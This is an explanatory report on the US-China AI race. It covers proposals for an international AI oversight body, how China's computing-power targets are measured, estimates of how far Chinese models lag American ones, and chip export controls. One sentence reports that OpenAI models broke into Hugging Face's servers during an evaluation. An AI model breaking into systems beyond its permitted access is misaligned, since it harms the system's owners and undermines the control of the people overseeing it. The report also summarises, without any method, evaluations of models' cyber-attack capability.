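# The US-China AI competition and whether China would cooperate in an international AI oversight body

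## What would an AI oversight body do, and why is China's cooperation in doubt?

An international oversight body for artificial intelligence (AI) would let governments jointly monitor the development of advanced AI and, in stronger versions, restrict it. No worldwide body has such powers today. Researchers, campaigners and some heads of AI companies have proposed various forms of one, and every proposal has to take account of China and the United States. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a paper from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, calls them "the two leading AI superpowers". They are also rivals, and observers disagree about whether China would accept oversight of its AI, and of what kind.

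### Compute, frontier models and open weights

An AI model is a computer program that learns from data. During training, its developer runs a huge number of calculations to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does. Compute is the processing capacity, mainly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run models. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, calls compute "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models".

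A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) noted that the frontier models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. The paper also explained that compute interests would-be overseers because outsiders have a better chance of noticing who is building advanced AI as long as it depends on very large computing resources.

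Developers mainly release models as either closed or open-weight. The maker of a closed model such as ChatGPT keeps the parameters (also called weights) and offers access through its own service, so it can alter or withdraw the model. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone can download, run and change them. China's AI industry has consistently favoured open release, according to Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, while the leading American companies keep their best models closed. The type of release matters greatly to an overseer because nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it.

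### Why both countries would have to belong

The case for international oversight rests on dangers that cross borders. Ho and colleagues pointed to models that could help someone devise toxic chemicals or write software to attack power grids and other infrastructure. Strict rules at home do not protect a country from a model built or misused abroad. Governments also hesitate to restrain their own companies when they think a rival will not do the same.

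In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts convened by the Secretary-General, considered a new agency with powers of verification and enforcement but declined to recommend one. It concluded that nobody had yet made the case for such an agency and that governments showed little interest in an expensive new organisation. But it named developments that might change its answer, including the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain and any sign of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts.

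In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. The following week, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. *Pacing the Frontier* states that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

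Such an effort would have no view inside the leading AI companies if the United States stayed out, and without China it would miss developers whose models, according to Hajdari, perform almost as well as American ones.

If one country stayed out, the other would also be less willing to hold back. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for American Progress, quotes him but urges the two governments to try anyway. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued since September that AI development must slow down. But he too opposes a US pause that leaves China out, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

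A group of like-minded countries could start an oversight body on its own. Ho and colleagues thought such a group would reach decisions more easily but might find it harder to enlist other countries later. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, doubts that a partial arrangement could manage the hard problems, because they require the direct involvement of both the US and China.

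### Five levels of power

Scholars usually sort proposals by function. Ho and colleagues describe four kinds of institution, and Maas and Villalobos's *International AI Institutions* (2023) distinguishes seven, with 49 proposals among them. To ask who would join, it is more useful to sort by power, since power is what a member state gives up. Five levels cover the range:

1. Talks and hotlines, through which governments compare views and warn each other of danger. Example: the channel for serious AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026.
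2. A scientific panel that reports on the evidence and leaves policy to governments. Example: the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts began a three-year term in February 2026.
3. An organisation for standards and training, which writes common rules and helps countries apply them. Example: the Codex Alimentarius Commission, whose food standards have worldwide recognition but no force of their own.
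4. An inspectorate that verifies whether states keep their commitments. Example: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.
5. An authority that can forbid or halt training. Example: the Atomic Development Authority, a plan from the early nuclear age that governments never carried out.

A government gives up very little by holding talks. The new US-China AI Dialogue does not require either side to stop anything. In remarks from November 2026 that appear in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected it to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and to let the two sides compare methods of testing models before release.

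A scientific panel commits governments to little more, though its findings can embarrass them. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) describes the UN panel as the first global scientific body for assessing AI's real-world impact. Such bodies are usually modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarizes climate science without prescribing policy. For one of its assessments, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers. Ho and colleagues warned that research on the risks of advanced AI was far more limited, which leaves more room for politics to influence a panel's findings.

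Countries can enforce international standards even when the body that writes them cannot. They close their airspace to flights from places that lack certification by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), and Ho and colleagues suggested that countries might refuse AI imports on similar grounds. ICAO also audits its members, so it is partly an inspectorate. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026 along with a promise of training places for developing countries, has begun with standard-setting.

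Inspection is much more demanding, and it can be more or less strict. In the mildest form, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. In a stricter form, outside reviewers check whether a country has adopted the agreed rules and enforces them. In the strictest form, inspectors would look for large data centres and go inside. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to become harder with each step, because governments fear that inspectors will expose state secrets and that rivals will cheat undetected.

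The IAEA overcame some of those fears by offering states help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for accepting safeguards, and 182 states have signed its comprehensive safeguards agreements. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI saw limits to the comparison because nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, while AI weapons will probably be neither. That objection applies less to training frontier models, which for now requires large installations.

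The most far-reaching proposals would create an authority with the power to halt AI development. The campaign group PauseAI wants an agency that would have to approve new training runs above a certain size. Other proposals in the *International AI Institutions* review would let a global watchdog intercept unlawful attempts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. One group conceded that its version would be "functionally equivalent to a world government" for containing AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) identifies another difficulty, the lack of an international consensus on AI risk comparable to the reaction to the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945. Even that reaction did not lead to the creation of the Atomic Development Authority.

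China might therefore cooperate at some levels and not at others. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on the incident channel in September 2026. In December, AsiaOne reports, Amodei put the chances of China joining a global pause at "very low", adding "but we should try". His estimate is compatible with the September agreement because a hotline and a halt to training require very different commitments. In an earlier case from arms control, governments similarly agreed to ban biological weapons but then failed to agree on how to verify the ban.

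China might also restrain its AI without joining an oversight body. Amodei thought the more realistic route to a global slowdown was for democracies to tighten security and export controls on chips and other technology, while China limited its own AI development because AI threatens the Communist Party.

### The sceptical argument

Doubts about China's cooperation mostly concern its motives. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

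1. China is racing for supremacy in AI, as its plan to raise national computing power by 50 per cent shows.
2. China's government puts the national interest first.
3. Its energy policy shows it doing so despite its international promises.
4. China would therefore not accept international oversight of its AI.

The computing plan is evidence of how badly China wants to lead, and the energy record is evidence of how it treats a promise that has become inconvenient. The sceptic's conclusion also depends on the often unstated premise that oversight would do China more harm than good.

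Sceptics can point to what Chinese officials and experts said in September 2026, after Amodei published a long essay in favour of slowing down. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, answered within days that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance (Lim, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, 2026). Lian Jye Su, of the research firm Omdia, judged China "definitely not receptive" to a pause on terms shaped by American firms and described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing (The News International, *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026).

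An article in the state-run Global Times, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), went further, quoting Chinese experts who saw the American camps for and against a slowdown as both aiming to contain China. Anyone in Beijing who believes this will see a foreign inspector as working for a competitor. That would be reason to doubt China's cooperation even if it negotiates in good faith.

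### The contrary argument

The case for expecting cooperation also starts from self-interest:

1. China has asked for global rules on AI since 2023.
2. It shares the danger, because an AI system beyond human control would threaten China as well.
3. It joins international regimes that serve its interests.
4. China would therefore accept oversight that protects it, provided the terms are equal.

In November 2023 China, the United States and other governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which Hajdari calls the first international agreement on AI safety. In 2026 Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, promised to consult other countries through the UN on major questions of AI governance, as the state-owned China Daily (2026) reported. Some weeks later, in September, Beijing called for a framework under UN leadership and said that no single nation or company could find effective solutions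 alone, according to the Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework* (2026). But Camp and Bachman found that Chinese and American policy statements conflict over the UN's role and over the values that AI rules should reflect.

The Center for American Progress argues that self-interest gives the Communist Party a reason to worry about rogue AI. The party's core interest is to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could end its rule. The think tank suspects that the party worries less about Chinese laboratories, which the party believes it can manage, than about an American company that rushes out a model under pressure from investors. If so, Beijing has a reason to want some information about what AI companies in California are doing. Xi said at WAICO's launch that countries must "ensure that AI is always under human control".

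Cooperation between adversaries has some precedent. Werbach notes that during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union found common interests in preventing accidental nuclear escalation, slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, and limiting chemical and biological weapons.

China's conditions for cooperating matter as much as its willingness. According to Lim, Beijing wants an equal seat where countries set the standards. Before the September talks, Chinese state television published a post that many observers took as a statement of terms. According to the post, which the Center for American Progress quotes, negotiators should separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition", and Washington should first prove that any rules bind American companies equally.

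Both arguments assume that China will follow its interests, but they differ over what those interests are. For some uses of AI, China's interests may be mixed. An AI system that finds unknown flaws in software endangers every country that relies on computers, but it is also valuable to armed forces and intelligence services. Werbach expects neither China nor the United States to give up such abilities.

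## What was China's plan to raise computing power by 50 per cent, and what does it show?

The 50 per cent figure in the sceptical argument comes from the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued the plan in October 2023 with the internet regulator, the Ministry of Education, the National Health Commission, the central bank and the commission that supervises state-owned companies. The plan set targets for the end of 2025, so the results are now available.

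The main goal was more than 300 EFLOPS of compute in China's data centres. One EFLOPS is a quintillion (10^18) arithmetic operations a second, which MIIT equated with about 500,000 ordinary server processors or two million laptops. The total covers general-purpose servers, supercomputers and what Chinese officials call "intelligent" compute, meaning chips suited to AI. The plan has yearly targets for compute, storage and networks:

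| Target | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute (EFLOPS) | 220 | 260 | 300 |
| AI share of compute | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| AI computing centres | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Data storage (exabytes) | 1,200 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| Share of storage that is advanced, such as flash drives | 25% | 28% | 30% |
| Key sites with access to the optical transport network | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Use of newer routing technologies such as SRv6 | 20% | 30% | 40% |
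| Compliance with limits on delay between data-centre hubs | 65% | 75% | 80% |

The "key sites" are places such as hospitals, banks, universities and government offices. An exabyte is roughly a billion gigabytes.

The six bodies called for better energy efficiency, more renewable power, liquid cooling, and data centres in caves and under the sea, but the plan set no numerical targets for any of these. Its glossary does define the usual measure of efficiency, power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the total electricity a data centre consumes divided by the amount that reaches the computing equipment. A perfect score is 1.

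### Fifty per cent or thirty?

TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, reported in October 2023 that China aimed to raise its computing power by "more than 50%". It cited the ministry's figures of 180 EFLOPS for 2022 and growth of 9.4 per cent by June 2023, which gives about 197 EFLOPS. Reaching the target of 300 EFLOPS by the end of 2025 would mean a rise of 52 per cent in two and a half years, or about 18 per cent a year.

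Other reports put the increase at 30 per cent because they measure the same target from a later starting point, the 230 EFLOPS that China had reached by the end of 2023.

Eighteen per cent a year is slow for this industry. *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (2024), a survey of advanced computing by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, estimated that the world's total compute grew by 54 per cent in 2023. It put AI compute alone at 875 EFLOPS, nearly double the 451 of a year earlier. In China, AI compute rose by 74.1 per cent in 2024 and general-purpose compute by 20.6 per cent, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported by Gu (谷).

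If China had merely met its target of 300 EFLOPS, its share of the world's compute would probably have shrunk. Officials may well have regarded that target as a minimum. China beat the plan's 2023 target by 10 EFLOPS within three months of the plan's publication.

### How much the unit hides

A total in EFLOPS means little without the precision of the arithmetic, which is the number of bits used to represent each number. Scientific simulations usually need 64 bits, while much AI work needs only 16 or even 8, and chips process shorter numbers faster. Dongarra (2026) lists the Chinese processor in a Shenzhen supercomputer at 60.3 trillion operations a second with 64-bit numbers, 120.6 trillion with 32-bit numbers and 241.2 trillion with 16-bit numbers.

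The gap is much wider on chips designed for AI. The Nvidia H100, an American chip that many developers have used to train large models, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits because it has special circuits for multiplying matrices. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, it performs about 67 trillion.

If AI makes up 35 per cent of 300 EFLOPS, the plan called for 105 EFLOPS of AI compute. That equals about 106,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or about 1.6 million at standard 32-bit precision. A few very large data centres could hold 106,000 H100s, but 1.6 million would require a huge national build-out.

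MIIT did not disclose the precision used for its target, but it was very likely 32 bits. CAICT's *中国算力发展指数白皮书* (2023), a white paper on China's computing power, uses the ministry's figure of 180 EFLOPS for 2022. According to its annex, CAICT measures AI servers at 16 bits and supercomputers at 64, then converts everything to 32 bits before adding it up. The plan's glossary also equates one EFLOPS with five Tianhe-2A supercomputers. Tianhe-2A has a peak of about 0.1 EFLOPS at 64 bits and about twice that at 32, so five of them add up to one EFLOPS only at 32 bits.

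The figure of 1.6 million H100s may still be wrong, because the number depends on how the statisticians convert a 16-bit rating, and CAICT gives no conversion factor. If they simply halve the rating, 105 EFLOPS equals only about 212,000 H100s.

A second ambiguity is how to count computing power. In the white paper, CAICT reported 180 EFLOPS for 2022 by adding up the capacity of data centres, but 302 EFLOPS by adding up the country's computing equipment, which it estimated mainly from six years of server shipments. By the second method, China had passed the 2025 target before the ministries wrote the plan.

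The official figures jumped in 2025. At the end of 2024, China had 280 EFLOPS of computing power, including 90 for AI, according to ministry figures that the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) published. For the first quarter of 2025, the ministry reported 748 EFLOPS of AI compute. China's AI capacity cannot have grown eightfold in three months. The unit probably changed, since CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a study of AI data centres, labels the next figure in the series, 788 EFLOPS for June 2025, as 16-bit.

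The ministry added that the 748 EFLOPS was 35 per cent of the national total. Taken literally, that implies a total of more than 2,100 EFLOPS, compared with 280 a few months earlier. The percentage probably came from the old accounts and the 748 EFLOPS from the new ones.

The jump from 90 to 748 allows a rough guess at the missing conversion factor. If one EFLOPS in the old figures corresponds to about eight in the new, the plan's 105 EFLOPS of AI compute was equivalent to about 850,000 H100s. The estimate could be well off, because the ministry may also have changed which data centres it counts.

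Comparing figures measured in different units produces some startling claims. *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (The Star, April 2026) compared a new ministry figure of 1,882 EFLOPS with China's entries in the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers. Some experts it quoted suspected a "dark pool" of unreported compute. But the Top500 ranks individual machines by a 64-bit test, and owners choose whether to enter. Because the ranking doesn't cover all of a country's data centres, most of the gap can be explained without secret compute.

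Provincial figures are just as easy to misread. Guizhou, a poor, mountainous province that has become a data-centre hub, reported more than 150 EFLOPS for 2025, over 90 per cent of it for AI, according to China Daily (2026). Jiangsu, on the rich east coast, reported 88.29 EFLOPS, according to the Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). Neither announcement states the numerical precision used, and both provinces were probably using the new scale, so Guizhou's figure can't safely be read as half the national target.

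Officials could change how they measure computing power again, this time by adopting 8-bit numbers as their standard. An engineer at the Chinese chip company Moore Threads, quoted in the Henan government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025), explained that moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles computing efficiency. The change could therefore double what many existing chips add to the national total, without any new purchases.

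### Did China meet the target?

China almost certainly met the plan's 2025 target. It had 280 EFLOPS of computing power at the end of 2024, above that year's target of 260, and AI's share was 32 per cent, above the planned 30. It needed only another 7 per cent in 2025.

The headline figures for the end of 2025 cover only AI compute, so they don't allow a strict check. Zhang Yunming, a vice minister, put China's AI compute at 1,590 EFLOPS in Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). The National Data Administration, another government agency, later gave the same number, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Dividing by eight converts this to about 200 EFLOPS on the old scale. Adding the 190 EFLOPS of other compute that China had a year earlier brings the total to about 390, well above 300, with AI making up half.

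In the new series, AI compute grew by only 5 per cent between the first quarter and the middle of 2025, then doubled in the second half. IDC had forecast 1,037 EFLOPS for 2025, and the official figure was about 50 per cent higher. China may have opened many new data centres in those months, or the ministry may have widened its count. AI compute has since risen more steadily, to 2,185 EFLOPS by the end of June 2026.

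Storage capacity was also on course. According to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025), Xiong Jijun, another vice minister, reported more than 1,680 exabytes by mid-2025, against a year-end target of 1,800. Xiong also gave an average power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.42, meaning that for every 100 units of electricity used for computing, Chinese data centres used another 42 on cooling and other overheads.

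### The target for 2030

In September 2026 the ministry published a successor, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), its plan for the information and communications industry for 2026 to 2030. The new target is 9,800 EFLOPS of AI compute by 2030, about six times the 2025 level. Unlike the earlier plan, this one sets no target for total compute but does include an efficiency target, a power usage effectiveness (PUE) below 1.2 for new large data centres.

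Reaching 9,800 EFLOPS would require growth of 44 per cent a year, more than double the pace of the 2023 plan. The ministry again does not state the numerical precision. If the figure is for 16-bit calculations, like the one for June 2025, it equals the computing power of about 9.9 million H100s.

*China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (Ma, 2026) reported that China will invest 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) in information infrastructure over the five years, up from 3.7 trillion in the previous five. Both sums cover mobile and broadband networks as well as data centres. The ministry therefore expects six times the AI compute from a budget that barely grows. It must be counting on cheaper and faster chips, on a shift of money away from networks, or on spending by companies outside these statistics.

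### Is it evidence of a race?

The 2023 plan is poor evidence of a race for supremacy in AI. It covers computing in general, and nearly two-thirds of the planned capacity is not for AI. The six bodies wanted compute for factories, ports, hospitals, schools, power grids, high-frequency trading, libraries, art galleries and gymnasiums. This explains why the health commission and the central bank signed it. The text does not mention AGI, military uses or any rival country.

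National totals are also a poor measure of who can build a frontier model. Training one takes a single cluster of ten thousand or more advanced chips, according to CAICT, while a small local centre can only adapt or run existing models. A hundred small centres add as much to the EFLOPS count as one large cluster, but they are far less useful for frontier training. Chinese companies are trying to make separate sites more useful for training by linking them. In one trial, China Unicom trained a model across 300 kilometres and got at least 95 per cent of the performance of a single cluster.

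Much of the capacity also delivers less than its rated computing power. CAICT found that some AI centres were used far more than others, and said that those built by local governments and state-owned investors in particular needed to deliver more value. Even in a busy cluster, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40 to 50 per cent of theoretical speed is a good result in training. Some local officials seem to have built centres before finding users for them. This is a familiar result of Chinese industrial policy, and it suggests enthusiasm for construction more than a focused drive to build the most powerful model.

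Sceptics who argue that China is racing have better evidence than the old 50 per cent target, particularly the ministry's 2026 plan. An article that the Chinese Academy of Engineering published in 2025 calls computing power "the battleground for global technological supremacy", and CAICT wrote in 2023 that countries use compute to compete for dominance. In the 2026 plan, the ministry describes its industry as a strategic frontier of international competition, calls for clusters of 100,000 chips, and wants military and civilian technical standards to have more in common.

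Both plans also favour Chinese technology. In 2023 the ministries asked for "independently controllable" solutions and for trials of key products, including the graphics processors that AI depends on. The 2026 plan calls for greater efforts to adapt data centres to domestic chips. American export controls give Beijing an obvious reason for this, and it would do the same whether it hoped to dominate or merely feared being cut off.

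The inference that China would refuse rules because it is building computing power is weaker still. Countries build many power stations and airliners and still accept international standards for them. Neither plan addresses limits on AI or foreign inspection, and their international provisions are mostly commercial. The 2023 plan encourages companies to build data centres abroad, especially in countries that belong to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and to cooperate with foreigners on technology and standards. In 2026 the ministry added support for international organisations that China itself has founded. These provisions are consistent with China wanting to help write the rules, at least on standards, but they don't show how it would respond to an inspectorate.

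A government that has invested heavily in data centres, and has promised their services to hospitals and factories, will resist any rule that leaves the centres idle. But a limit on training the most powerful models would affect only the few clusters large enough for that work, so most of the promised services could continue.

The published totals would be of little use to an overseer, who would need to know how many chips there are, of which types and in which buildings. None of that can be worked out from an EFLOPS figure of unknown precision. The Chinese government is collecting more of this information for its own purposes. The 2023 plan called for a system to monitor computing networks, and the 2026 plan extends automated monitoring to data centres' efficiency and use of green power. Another plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, on linking computing centres, calls for standard identifiers for publicly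 available compute and a nationwide connection by 2028. Beijing may soon have a fairly good register of its larger data centres, but these plans don't commit it to showing that register to anyone else.

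## How close is the race between American and Chinese AI?

By most independent estimates from 2026, the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind the best American ones. The two countries differ much more in their resources. The United States has several times as much AI compute and attracts far more private investment, while China adds power capacity about ten times as fast.

### The Stanford figure

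The most widely quoted measure comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. In March 2026, the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503 points on Arena, a public ranking. The top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464, a gap of 39 points, or 2.7 per cent.

Arena users compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The votes produce ratings like those of chess players, in which only the differences mean anything. Under the standard chess formula, a model that is *d* points ahead wins with probability

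1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A 39-point gap means users would prefer the American answer about 56 per cent of the time. The 2.7 per cent figure means much less, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut it to 1.6 per cent without changing any votes.

In May 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 Arena points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. The gap was therefore more than 300 points, and users would have preferred GPT-4 in at least 85 per cent of comparisons. Press reports can give the impression that the gap fell from 1,300 points to 39. Fortune (2026), for example, wrote that GPT-4 "led with more than 1,300 Arena points", which was its score rather than its lead.

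Chinese models did most of their catching up before 2025. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 came within 5 points of the leading American model on Arena, closer than any Chinese model was in March 2026. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that companies can tune their models to Arena, partly by testing several variants before publishing one.

### How many months behind?

Other evaluators test a Chinese model on tasks with checkable answers, then find when an American model first did as well. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind American models.

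CAISI borrows a method from school examinations, with models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit the results. It gives equal weight to cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, then converts ability to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving. The American model that most closely matched DeepSeek's was GPT-5, which was eight months old.

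DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured 90 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96 for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, the two models scored 44 and 78.

CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win. When it published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced through CAISI's parent agency, NIST, that "American AI dominates". But CAISI committed to its tests for V4 Pro before it saw the results, which left little room to pick tests that flattered American models.

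Later Chinese models did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released in June, was comparable to an American model from December 2025. The lag was six months overall and four months in cyber security.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached similar figures for cyber security. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that AISI found leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 have been Chinese. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Its more recent comparison of open-weight and closed models puts the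 lag at four months since January 2026.

In July the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in Arena's test of building web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described how the release upset earlier estimates of an American lead of six to twelve months. Kimi K3 trailed the best American models on harder tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models got past step 28. In a separate test with 41 flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so in about 20 cases.

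Two months later, Zhipu seems to have closed much of the gap in this field. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee concluded that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month lead in cyber security.

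### Why the estimates differ

In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, a headline in Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months. Both figures may be right, since the first measures the gap in scores rather than time.

Public tests tend to make trailing models look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers know the questions and some of the answers may end up in the training data. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on public and private benchmarks, found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost half. It also identified an error that can overstate the gap. Researchers often run Chinese open-weight models on other companies' servers to keep their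 test questions private, and a badly configured server can make a model look worse than it is.

The size of the gap also depends on which American model is compared. Counting only models on general release leaves out the most capable ones. On PortBench, China's GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61 per cent and Mythos Preview, which is not on general release, scored 80 per cent. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, but they have less compute to train them.

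A gap measured on a single date can also mislead, because leading companies release new models every few months. The gap narrows when a Chinese model comes out and widens again with the next American one. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year.

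A shorter lag does not always mean the follower is closer in ability. If the leader is improving faster, it may make as much progress in four months as it used to make in seven. Epoch AI's index shows some sign of this. Late in 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was about 9 points ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the strongest Chinese models. In 2026, the average gap between closed and open-weight models was still 8 points, although the lag had fallen to four months. The two comparisons don't cover quite the same models, so the evidence is only suggestive.

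The lowest estimate of the lag is two to three months, from *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* by Graylin, who worked in the technology industry in China for 35 years. Graylin relies partly on which models people use most, and people often choose a cheap model over a better one. For tasks that a frontier developer or an army would care about, the range of four to eight months has better support.

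### Compute and chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 per cent. Its data set covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total and ended in early 2025, so the shares are rough.

China reported 2,185 EFLOPS of AI compute for mid-2026. At 16-bit precision, that would equal about 2.2 million H100s, enough for 22 clusters of 100,000 chips. But much of it is in small centres, and Chinese companies also need it to serve their customers.

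The gap in compute is clearer between individual companies than in national totals. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. A developer with less compute can run fewer experiments, so it finds fewer improvements of its own.

Even so, a very large advantage in compute can produce only a small advantage in ability. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, an American company, used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, some 33 times the roughly 1.5 × 10^25 that Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. The models scored only 2 points apart on Epoch AI's index. Both compute figures are speculative, and Alibaba's model came out two months later. Still, followers need much less compute because they can learn from what the leaders have already tried,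 an effect known as knowledge spillover.

China is weakest in domestic chip production. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. Nvidia sells millions. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and Huawei has expanded since. But Graylin, who opposes most of the controls, also says Chinese chips are one to two generations behind the best Western ones.

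The American lead in chips is vulnerable because Nvidia and its American rivals design their processors in the United States but most of the manufacturing takes place in Taiwan. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls hardware the clearest American advantage but warns that it depends on exposed supply chains. According to research summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, China is even more exposed to an interruption in chip supplies.

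### Investment and electricity

Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, according to AI Index figures reported by The Next Web (2026). This 23-to-1 ratio overstates the difference because it excludes state money and what large companies such as Alibaba and Google spend from their own profits. The House committee found that Chinese developers keep operating despite heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. American companies, however, have much more profit to spend than Chinese companies. JPMorganChase cites an estimate that US firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025.

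China has the advantage in electricity. Its National Energy Administration reported generating capacity of about 3,890 gigawatts at the end of 2025, roughly 540 more than a year earlier. The United States added about 53 gigawatts in the same year, according to its Energy Information Administration. Most of China's new capacity is solar and wind, which produce power only part of the time, so the difference in electricity generated by the new capacity is smaller than the ten-to-one difference in the capacity itself.

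China's advantage in electricity will matter more if it gets more chips. American companies can buy the best processors but often have to wait years for a grid connection, whereas Chinese companies can get power but not enough good processors. Plentiful electricity also helps Chinese data centres compensate for less efficient chips by running more of them, but for now the supply of chips limits training in China more than the supply of power does.

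### How American chip controls work

The US Commerce Department controls exports to China in several ways at once:

1. It sets a limit on chip performance, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An exporter needs a licence to sell China anything above the limit.
2. It applies the same rule to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Taiwanese manufacturers therefore cannot simply sell to China instead.
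3. It restricts the machines, software and memory that China would need to make advanced chips itself. The Netherlands and Japan, which produce some of the most important machines, have added controls of their own.
4. It keeps an Entity List of companies that need a licence for even ordinary American technology. Huawei and Zhipu are both on it.

Washington has changed the rules repeatedly since 2022. Nvidia answered each of the early changes with a new chip just inside the limit.

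| Date | Change |
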